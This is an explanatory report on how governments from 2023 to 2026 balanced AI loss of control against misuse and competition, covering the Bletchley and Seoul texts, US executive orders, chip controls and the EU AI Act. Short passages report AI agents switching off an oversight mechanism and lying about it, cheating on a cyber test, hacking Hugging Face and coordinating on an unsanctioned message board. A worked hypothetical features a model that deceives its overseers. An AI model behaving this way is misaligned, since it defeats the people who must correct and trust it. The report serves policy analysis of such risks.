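# How governments have weighed AI misalignment against misuse and competition, 2023 to 2026

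## Misalignment, misuse and competition, and how to read a government's priorities

Governments have three main worries about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems may escape the control of the people who run them, people may use the systems to do harm, and rival states may get ahead in building them. Since the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, these worries have shaped declarations, laws, state testing institutes and budgets. The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

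### The three concerns

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives a harmless example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin. In a more serious example from laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

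Officials seldom write "misalignment" and usually refer to "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The two are related but differ because, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a developer might keep a misaligned system in check with sufficient safeguards. Researchers dispute whether any safeguards would suffice for a very capable system. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control depends on three conditions: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it tends to use them that way, and its deployment gives it the opportunity. Using evidence from before December 2025, the report's experts judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities. Some thought future outcomes as extreme as human extinction were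 plausible, while others expected monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour or doubted that systems would ever have the capabilities.

The definition also varies in breadth. The same experts reserve the term for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) includes any system that resists or circumvents human oversight. An agent that evades a monitor for an afternoon before an engineer shuts it down meets only the broader definition.

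Misuse means that a person or a state deliberately uses AI to do harm. An ordinary example is a criminal gang using a model to write malicious code to break into computer systems. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. A graver fear is that AI will help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon.

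Unlike misalignment and misuse, which are dangers, competition is an aim in which a government seeks to lead rival states in AI technology, industry or military power. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The plan, as recorded in the AGORA database of AI policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), starts from the premise that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Competition can also make the dangers worse. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) lists competitive dynamics as a risk in its own right, because developers or states in a race are more likely to release unsafe systems.

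Bias, privacy, jobs and child safety make claims on the same officials' time.

### Where the concerns overlap

In July 2026 agents that the American developer OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated the attack on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. For Hugging Face this was a cyberattack, but no person had ordered it. It began with agents cheating on a test of their cyber skills, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Schwab and colleagues note that UK AISI, the British state institute that tests frontier models, also recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten of its own evaluation runs.

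Such an event results from a control failure but takes the form of a computer crime, so a government can classify it as either. The choice matters because officials who see only the crime will ask for stronger security controls. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

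A single test can also be relevant to both misuse and misalignment. Suppose a state institute checks whether a model can copy itself to a new server without help. A criminal could use that ability to spread an attack, and a misaligned model could use it to escape its developer's control. Uuk and colleagues make this point about tests of both self-replication and persuasion, and recommend them to regulators with tight budgets partly for that reason. An outside observer can therefore learn little from a programme of autonomy tests about which danger the institute has in mind. Tests of propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when nobody asks for it, are better evidence, because misuse needs only a capable model and a human who supplies the intent. An institute that tests whether models deceive their overseers unprompted is probably worried about misalignment.

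Competition can also lead a government to fund research that would help against misalignment, and its budget can list that work under military advantage. The AGORA text of the Action Plan includes a defence research programme on AI interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output) and AI control. The stated reason is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and national security.

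How governments rank these concerns matters to people deciding where to put safety work. If governments already pay for tests of hacking and weapons knowledge, another grant there may add little, and the study of loss of control is left to charities, universities and companies. But there is also some reason to work on the risks governments already prioritize, because findings need an official with a mandate to receive them, and work on a danger that no agency covers may go unread. Uuk and colleagues write that regulators who overrate loss of control may neglect more immediate and measurable harms, while those who underrate it may find that safeguards have fallen behind the technology.

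### Five signs of priority

Governments do not publish a ranking of their worries, so observers have to infer it from five signs: public statements, binding law, the mandates of institutions, money and staff, and conduct after an incident. Political scientists have long used records of this kind. *Representation, Agendas and Institutions* (Bevan and Jennings, 2014) compares executive speeches, laws and budgets in the United States and Britain from 1951 to 2003 with polls on what the public thought was the most important problem. Speeches are easier to change than budgets, because a minister can add a paragraph in an afternoon, while new spending has to compete with other uses of the money. A shift in spending is therefore better evidence of a changed priority, though it tends to come later.

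Officials' public statements show what they want others to believe about their concerns. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *Decoding Intentions* that a statement becomes credible when the speaker will suffer political, reputational or financial harm for going back on it. A public commitment to test AI models can meet that standard, and so can heavy investment in testing facilities. Statements that don't meet it can still be useful evidence. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones (2006), in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, say that serious policy change becomes more likely when government attention to an issue rises. They reject an older view in their field that politicians give the most attention to issues they intend to do nothing about.

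Terms also lose meaning as officials pass them on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups loss of control with everyday unreliability under the heading "malfunctions". The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a short summary for the public, also titled *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), in which the example of a malfunction is misleading information.

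Binding law shows what a government will force somebody to do, but readers can mistake a law's mention of a risk for a duty to address it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades how a policy treats each kind of risk on a scale from no consideration to a mention without detail, some guidelines, clear requirements and finally a comprehensive framework. Schwab and colleagues apply a stricter filter, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions they mapped were in binding law. They search each text for loss of control and CBRN weapons before checking whether it concerns general-purpose AI, because a law on AI in general may still contain a relevant clause. They then count only provisions that act on the risk, not those that cite it as background.

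They also sort prohibitions by whether they ban a capability (what a system can do), a use (what somebody does with it) or an outcome (a specified harm, whoever or whatever caused it). In their sample, bans on uses were nearly four times as common as bans on capabilities. That pattern suits misuse better than misalignment, because a ban on a use requires a user who broke it, and a misaligned system may act without one.

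An institution's mandate shows what a government has told its experts to look for. The mandate of South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concentrates on risks such as CBRN weapons and cybersecurity. Uuk and colleagues read the difference as an implicit judgment about priorities. But a mandate may be broad on paper and narrow in practice. A change of name is weaker evidence than a mandate. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but only the institute's output can show whether its work changed. An institution's power also matters, and almost every evaluation body in the sample of Schwab and colleagues lacked the authority to act on what it found.

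A government's spending and staffing show which concerns it will give up other things to address. But published totals rarely separate misalignment, misuse and competition, and when one test serves two of them, any split of the spending is partly arbitrary. Secret work is a larger problem. Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their count because governments often do not publish their rules in those areas, and outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from no rule. Similarly, an intelligence agency could employ a large team to work on loss of control without the spending appearing in any public budget.

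What officials ask for after an incident shows what they think went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes. A government that wants to know why the agents attacked will seek similar access, while one that sees only a security breach will ask how they got in and what they took. But one incident is a small sample, officials and companies settle much in private, and governments can respond only to what they learn about.

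### The Bletchley phrase as a worked example

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warn of substantial risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human ...". Many later texts echo or avoid this sentence. The "unintended issues of control" are misalignment and the loss of control that may follow from it. Taken alone, the phrase gives misuse and misalignment equal weight.

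Two sentences later, the emphasis shifts slightly toward misuse. The signatories say they are especially concerned about "such risks" in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about the amplification of disinformation. These are the classic fields of misuse, and the text has no comparable example of a system escaping control. Still, "such risks" covers both misuse and loss of control, and an AI agent can break into a computer without a criminal directing it, so it would be wrong to read the whole passage as being about misuse. An earlier paragraph mentions bias and privacy as separate matters. The text does not include competition as an aim, which is unsurprising given that both the United States and China endorsed it.

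The signatories "encourage" developers to be transparent about their plans for preventing misuse and issues of control, but require nothing of them. On the five-step scale, loss of control is mentioned without detail, and even the mention is open to interpretation. A Cambridge researcher noted in CSER's *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* that key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined, and the UK government's own press release shortened the phrase to issues of control of frontier AI. One reader, quoted in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the wording "maybe B+" and observed that it stopped short of AI takeover. The declaration can fairly be classified as covering both misuse and loss of control, with more concrete language on misuse and no duty attached to either.

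### A test case

Rules that use different words are easier to compare when applied to the same hypothetical model. Its developer trained it with 2×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and earns more than $1 billion a year from it. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is a common legal measure of a model's size.) In tests, the model deceives its overseers, but it is weak at cyberattack and biology.

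At 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute, the model is large enough for the main laws to cover it. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The example includes the company's revenue so that a rule reserved for large companies also applies.

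Different rules would treat the model differently because it deceives its overseers but can't help much with hacking or weapons. It would pass if officials tested only for those two abilities. If a law required the developer to look for loss of control, the deception should come to light, and the question would then be what the developer must do about it. A duty triggered by harm would not apply, because nobody outside the laboratory has been harmed. This combination is artificial, since a model able to deceive its overseers would probably be a competent programmer too, but it isolates misalignment from misuse in a way that real models do not.

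The developer could also argue that the deception is an artefact of the test. Uuk and colleagues rated the research on strategic deception in AI models "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence and not a probability. Most of the experiments relied on explicit prompts or strong guidance, and none cleanly separated strategic reasoning from patterns a model had picked up in training. A law that lets the developer decide whether the deception is an artefact may therefore require very little, even if it mentions loss of control.

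## From Bletchley to Seoul, 2023 to 2024

The risk of losing control of AI entered major government documents within about a week in the autumn of 2023. Britain published a discussion paper with a section on it on 25 October. President Joe Biden signed an executive order that included it in a legal definition on 30 October, and 28 countries and the European Union referred to it in the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. Over the following year, officials set up institutes to test for it and asked companies to make promises about it.

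### The discussion paper and the summit's agenda

*Frontier AI* (2023), the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley delegates, gives loss of control its own section, alongside misuse and harms to society. The government noted that the paper did not represent official policy. Officials described two ways people could lose control. In the first, people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better than human staff, until taking control back would be too costly or risky. The officials thought this had already begun on a small scale. They cited recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients, both of which organisations continue to use.

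In the second, an AI system acts to increase its own influence. It would need a disposition to do so and the capability to overcome countermeasures. The disposition could come from unintended goals (misalignment) or from a person who deliberately gives the system a goal such as self-preservation, so misuse could also lead to a loss of control.

The evidence for this second route was thin in 2023. The officials cited a companion chatbot that quickly built intimacy with its users, and an experiment in which 1,500 people wrote with help from an opinionated model and then leaned towards its opinion. They also cited early research in which AI agents completed some tasks relevant to copying themselves, though no system could yet survive and spread on its own. They judged that such abilities did not yet pose significant risks. Many experts thought the danger very unlikely, while many others considered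 a permanent and catastrophic loss of control a real possibility. The officials concluded that the subject needed research however likely the danger was.

They wrote about misuse with more confidence, saying AI would "almost certainly" continue to make attacks easier for less skilled people, although experts disagreed about how much it would add to the risk of biological weapons. According to the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the government published two companion reports, and the one that drew on intelligence assessments dealt with attackers and their methods. So the intelligence material mostly supported concern about misuse.

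*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for participants, named misuse and loss of control as the two categories of risk on which the summit would focus. It gave examples of misuse, such as an attacker getting help with a biological or cyber attack, but described loss of control only as risks from "advanced systems that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions".

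On the first day, delegates discussed misuse and loss of control at separate tables. The chairs' summaries, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), show that delegates saw misuse as the more immediate danger. Participants at the misuse table, chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, thought that models of GPT-4's level already made attacks slightly easier. Those at the loss-of-control table, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, found current systems relatively easy to control because the systems needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time. They did not know whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human oversight, but saw too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models.

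The more drastic proposal came from the roundtable that discussed the more speculative danger. Teo's summary includes the possibility of greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, or even a pause, while safety research continued. Participants added that this would work only if governments could stop bad actors from getting round it. Britain published the summaries as the summit's chair, not as its own policy, so they show what participants were willing to discuss and do not commit any government.

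### What the signatories agreed to

The Declaration does not mention a pause. In the passages quoted in *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the signatories attribute both misuse and loss of control partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what the models can do. That reasoning favours research over rules, and much of what they agreed to is research. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies at home, which could differ with national circumstances. They also acknowledged the importance of regulation that is "pro-innovation and proportionate".

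The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and the larger European states, but not Russia. A text that both the United States and China could endorse was bound to be general, and the wide support for it is better evidence that diplomats had accepted loss of control as a legitimate subject than that any one signatory ranked it highly.

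A week later, British ministers went a little further, telling members in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that attendees had recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". Countries and leading companies had also agreed on a plan to test frontier models before and after release. The same statement records "a range of views" on which risks should come first.

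### The objection about present harms

Critics complained before the summit opened that distant dangers were drawing attention away from the harms AI was already causing. In an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, called the summit a missed opportunity and argued that it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, suggested in London on 1 November that the threat already feels existential to a person who loses a health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

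Participants at the summit also raised the objection. At a fourth roundtable, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, they described known societal risks of frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy" and human rights. They wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy and liability apply to AI before looking for new tools.

The organisers replied, in the introduction for participants, that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses. They thought domestic rules and international bodies such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process were better placed to deal with these. They also argued that a two-day meeting of about 100 people had to be narrow and should not duplicate that work. Ministers later added that addressing frontier risks and addressing existing harms were not mutually exclusive.

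The organisers' reply is reasonable as far as the agenda goes. It is weaker on political attention, because a prime minister who hosts a summit on one set of risks signals that those risks matter most, and because the domestic process the organisers pointed to was a white paper that at first proposed no new law. But Britain had no binding rule on loss of control either, so even if that risk crowded other harms out of the summit, it did not displace them in legislation.

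The discussion paper also makes the division look less sharp than either side suggested. It notes that a biased model can be seen as an alignment problem, since it behaves in a way its developers did not intend. Research that helps developers control what a model learns might therefore serve both causes. Funders would still have to choose between them, because a grant for studying whether models deceive their overseers would do little for someone rejected by a biased hiring tool.

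### Two institutes

On 2 November 2023, Britain turned the Frontier AI Taskforce it had set up earlier that year into the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). The United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind agreed to be partners, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document, states the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

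The document lists four areas for early evaluations:

1. Abilities that would help malicious people, for example in cybercrime, chemistry or biology.
2. Effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions.
3. The strength of the safeguards on AI systems.
4. Loss of control, including the ability to deceive human operators, to replicate without help and to adapt when people try to intervene.

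Under the fourth heading, the institute might also track whether people could use AI systems to build more powerful ones, because that could bring rapid advances. Loss of control is last on the list, but nothing in the document indicates that the areas are ranked. The list's summary refers to "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of control, but the fuller description of the fourth area mentions only abilities. Testing tendencies would be the clearer sign of concern about misalignment, and the founding text does not specify how much of this testing the institute would do.

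UK AISI was "not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe, would have no responsibility for release decisions, and depended on companies for access. If the developer in the test case had given it access, the evaluators would have had a clear mandate to look for signs that the model was deceiving its overseers. They could then have warned ministers and the company, but the company could still have released the model.

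Ministers backed the institute with money. They cited an initial £100 million for the Taskforce, which they said was more than any other country was spending on AI safety, and promised to continue its 2024 to 2025 funding annually for the rest of the decade if the need remained. The £100 million may overstate the spending on safety, because the Taskforce was also meant to find uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen British AI capabilities. In its third progress report, from early 2024, the AI Safety Institute said it had 23 technical researchers, planned to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing models before release.

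The American institute started with a vaguer remit. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reports that the White House announced the institute shortly after Biden's executive order and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department. At Bletchley, participants in the national policy roundtable noted that governments still had to work out what the new institutes would do. The executive order gave NIST several relevant jobs, chiefly writing guidelines for red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. NIST was also to produce guidance on evaluating harmful capabilities, for which the order gives two examples, cybersecurity and biosecurity. The American institute got more specific instructions only in October 2024.

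### Executive Order 14110

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) went further than the Declaration by requiring developers of potential "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. It did so under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

To meet the definition, a model must be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) and have a wide range of applications. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples of such a risk: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or obtain CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control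 or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

That third example put evasion of control on the same level as weapons and hacking in a legal definition, and a model could qualify through any one of the three. The wording does not specify who does the evading. It more naturally describes an AI system that deceives the people in charge of it, but it could also cover a person who uses a model to hide something from the authorities.

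A model with safeguards still meets the definition. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) explained that this clause is there because companies often train their models to refuse dangerous tasks, but others can undo that training for a few hundred dollars. This is an argument about misuse, because it assumes a user who wants the dangerous behaviour. If a developer tries to train deception out of a misaligned model, the problem is instead to tell whether the training worked or only taught the model to hide the deception better.

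Officials cannot easily tell in advance which models meet such a definition, so the order set a rule based on computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better rule, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. The order set no special threshold for models with worrying autonomy.

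Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report them. At that speed, a training run of 2×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 23 days, though real clusters run below their maximum.

The test case fits the definition reasonably well despite its weakness in biology and cyberattack, because its deception could qualify it under the third example. The developer might reply that the deception is an artefact of the tests, or that it does not amount to a high level of performance at a dangerous task. But the model, at 2×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, is over the provisional threshold, so the developer would have to report even if those arguments succeeded.

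It is less clear that the report would mention the deception. The company would describe its training plans, who holds the model's weights (the parameters needed to run a copy) and how it protects both from theft. It would also have to give the results of certain safety tests. Until NIST issued its guidelines, these were any tests it had done that related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The passage does not oblige the company to run such tests. A test that found only that the model lied to its overseers would fall outside the list unless the lying was part of one of those subjects.

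NIST could have closed this gap through its red-teaming guidelines. The order's definition of red-teaming covers "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which is broad enough to include deception, and once the guidelines existed, companies would have had to report their results on relevant tests. Even then, the reporting section gave the government information about the model but no power to stop its release. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

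The instructions to federal agencies focus more on misuse than the definition does. One subsection, devoted to AI and CBRN weapons, sets deadlines for an assessment by the Department of Homeland Security, a study by the National Academies and a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The Energy Department had to develop tests for nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats. The order's section on safety and security contains no comparable programme for AI that evades human control.

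The order put loss of control into a legal text and also covered the harms that the summit's critics had in mind. Four of its eight guiding principles concern workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy.

### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced three very different texts. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which made safety one of three "inter-related goals", alongside innovation and inclusivity. The declaration mentions neither misuse nor loss of control by name, only a "broad range of risks". From this text alone, loss of control would seem to have dropped off the agenda in the six months since Bletchley.

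A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU were much more specific. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they first recognised that severe risks could come from models that help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. They then recognised that such risks could also come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Unlike the Bletchley signatories, they gave examples: a model might get round its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself "without explicit human approval or permission".

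This was the clearest statement on loss of control that a large group of governments had made at a summit. The ministers alluded to misalignment with the word "propensity" and named it directly when they wrote of the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment". In the test case, the AI deceived its overseers, which closely matches the behaviour the ministers described.

The ministers still treated the two dangers differently. On weapons, they affirmed the importance of acting in line with existing treaties, such as the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. On the evasion of oversight, where no treaty existed, they called for more empirical data and for work with developers on safeguards. They planned to identify the thresholds at which frontier models would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards, and to develop proposals before the next summit, in France.

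Summaries left some of this out. The summary points at the top of the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release on the ministerial statement, mention biological and chemical weapons as the example of a severe risk. The Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* also gives chemical weapons as its example. Summaries make governments look more preoccupied with misuse than the full texts do, perhaps partly because weapons are easier to explain in a sentence.

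The signatories had also changed. Mexico and New Zealand joined the ministerial statement, but China, Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not. China, one of the two countries that mattered most for frontier AI, had therefore not endorsed the more explicit text on loss of control.

### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the third text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories. Zhipu.ai made these promises about severe risks although the Chinese government did not sign the summit's ministerial statement. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

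Under the voluntary commitments reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company should define the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it will keep its models below them. If its measures cannot do that, the company promises to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

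Taken literally, the companies' commitment to halt their models went further than anything governments had required. It covered development as well as release, so a company that crossed its own threshold halfway through training would have to stop. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitment.

The company set its own threshold, which was the weak point. It had promised to involve governments and others in that decision, but no outside body could overrule it. In the test case, the outcome would depend on what the developer had written beforehand. If its framework included a threshold for deceiving overseers, and no remedy worked, the developer would have promised to stop. If the framework had thresholds only for biological weapons and cyberattack, the model would remain below them, and the developer could release it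 without breaking its promise.

Breaking a public promise of this kind can still harm a company, but only if outsiders can see that the company has crossed a threshold. In most cases, the company would hold the test results.

### The memorandum and the San Francisco meeting

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the American institute a fuller set of tasks on 24 October 2024. The institute became the government's main contact for AI developers and would lead voluntary testing of frontier models before release. The memorandum listed the risks to test for in this order: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, "system autonomy", and others as appropriate. The Energy Department kept responsibility for nuclear risks.

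A second list applied to the first 180 days, when the institute was to try to test at least two models. It lists cyber operations first, then biological and chemical weapons, then the ability to "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", and finally the ability to automate the development of other models with such capabilities. The autonomy item could mean either a misaligned agent that does harm on its own or an agent that a criminal has released. As in the British list, loss of control comes after misuse, though the order alone is weak evidence of priority.

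The rest of the memorandum is better evidence because it shows where Biden set further deadlines. The National Security Agency got 120 days to develop classified tests of offensive cyber abilities, and the Energy Department got the same for nuclear and radiological risks. Three agencies had 210 days to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats. No agency received a similar assignment for autonomy. The institute also had to advise developers on measuring weapons and cyber risks, dealing with harassment and impersonation, and preventing malicious use. Loss of control was not on this list, but the institute could have added it because the list was not exhaustive. In the test case, the institute's mandate would have allowed but not required it to look for deception.

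The imbalance may exist because officials were more worried about misuse. Or they may have assigned the work they knew how to assign, since the government already employed experts on nuclear weapons, pathogens and hacking but had no department for AI systems that deceive their operators. The memorandum is consistent with both explanations. It does direct several agencies to prioritise research on AI safety, with interpretability as one possible subject, and a classified annex deals with adversaries' use of AI.

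The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. American officials had announced the plan at Seoul, where South Korea also promised to create an institute. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. The US Commerce Department said the network would first work on the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessment for advanced systems.

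American, British and Singaporean experts had also carried out a first joint test, on Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make up information and its abilities in several languages. They did not test for loss of control or dangerous misuse. Governments trying out shared methods need a subject on which they can exchange results freely, so the choice is weak evidence of what the members feared most.

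### Chip controls and the case for leading

While these governments were writing about shared dangers, the United States was also limiting what China could build. On 17 October 2023, two weeks before Chinese officials came to Bletchley, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips. Its first rules, from October 2022, covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, had then designed two chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, whose slower connections kept them outside the rules.

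The 2023 rule dropped the test of connection speed and relied on a measure called total processing performance. This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Data-centre chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. Nvidia's A100 does about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The A800 had the same processing power, so it now needed a licence too. The bureau also extended the licensing requirement to many more countries, partly to prevent buyers from routing chips to China through them.

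The bureau justified the controls by citing China's potential military use of AI, including in weapons and military planning, so they were partly a measure against misuse by a state. But they applied to Chinese universities and game companies as well as weapons laboratories, regardless of how safely a buyer would develop its models. They are better classified as a competition measure because their practical aim was to hold back a rival's capabilities.

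The chip export controls were also much more binding than anything the same government had adopted on loss of control. A company that exported a controlled chip without a licence faced criminal penalties, while the developer of a model that deceived its overseers had to file a report and could decline an invitation to have the model tested.

The memorandum of October 2024 reflects the same priority. Its first objective is American leadership in AI development, with safety as part of the aim. Biden therefore told agencies to speed up visas for foreign AI experts, make it easier to build data centres and power lines, and protect American developers from foreign spies. He warned that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors".

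Britain's version of competition was milder, and ministers treated safety as a field in which the country could lead. They wanted Britain to be a global hub for safety research and expected safer AI to encourage businesses and public services to adopt it. After Bletchley they announced £118 million for AI skills, slightly more than the Taskforce's initial £100 million.

The Biden administration argued in the memorandum that its aims did not conflict, because if America and like-minded countries stayed ahead, they could work together to reduce both misuse and accidents. That would be true if a lead gave developers time to slow down when tests went badly and they used that time, but neither the order nor the memorandum required them to do so. The British discussion paper lists geopolitical incentives among the pressures that lead people to hand important decisions over to AI systems, which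 is a reason to expect that developers would not slow down.

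## The European Union's rules on systemic risk, 2024 to 2026

The European Union put its rules for AI developers in a statute, the AI Act. The texts agreed at Bletchley and Seoul had required nothing of developers, and the American executive order that did impose requirements lasted less than 15 months. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions on general-purpose models took effect a year later, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to fine companies that break those provisions. The Act mentions loss of control only briefly, and most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025.

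### Which models the Act covers

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets three conditions for such a risk. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model.

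This definition applies regardless of who or what causes the harm. A terrorist helped by a model and a model that acts against its developer's wishes could both pose a systemic risk if the effects were large enough. But the risk has to come from frontier capabilities, so a weak model would fall outside the definition even if it constantly deceived its users.

Like Biden's order, the Act uses training compute as a stand-in for such capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, autonomy, access to tools and the number of businesses that use it.

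A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. The company can contest the presumption by using evidence of the model's capabilities to show that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

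The model in the test case is at 20 times the threshold. Its developer might point to the poor results in biology and hacking, but that argument would probably fail because a model this large is likely to match the leading models at other things. The deception would hardly matter at this stage, because classification depends much more on what a model can do than on what it tends to do.

### Recital 110 and the four duties

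The Act raises loss of control in *Recital 110*. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a European law and guide judges but create no duties. *Recital 110* repeats the Bletchley wording on intentional misuse and unintended issues of control, and attributes it to "international approaches". It also lists CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, bias, disinformation, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

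The duties are in Article 55. In the copy published by a non-profit, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk must:
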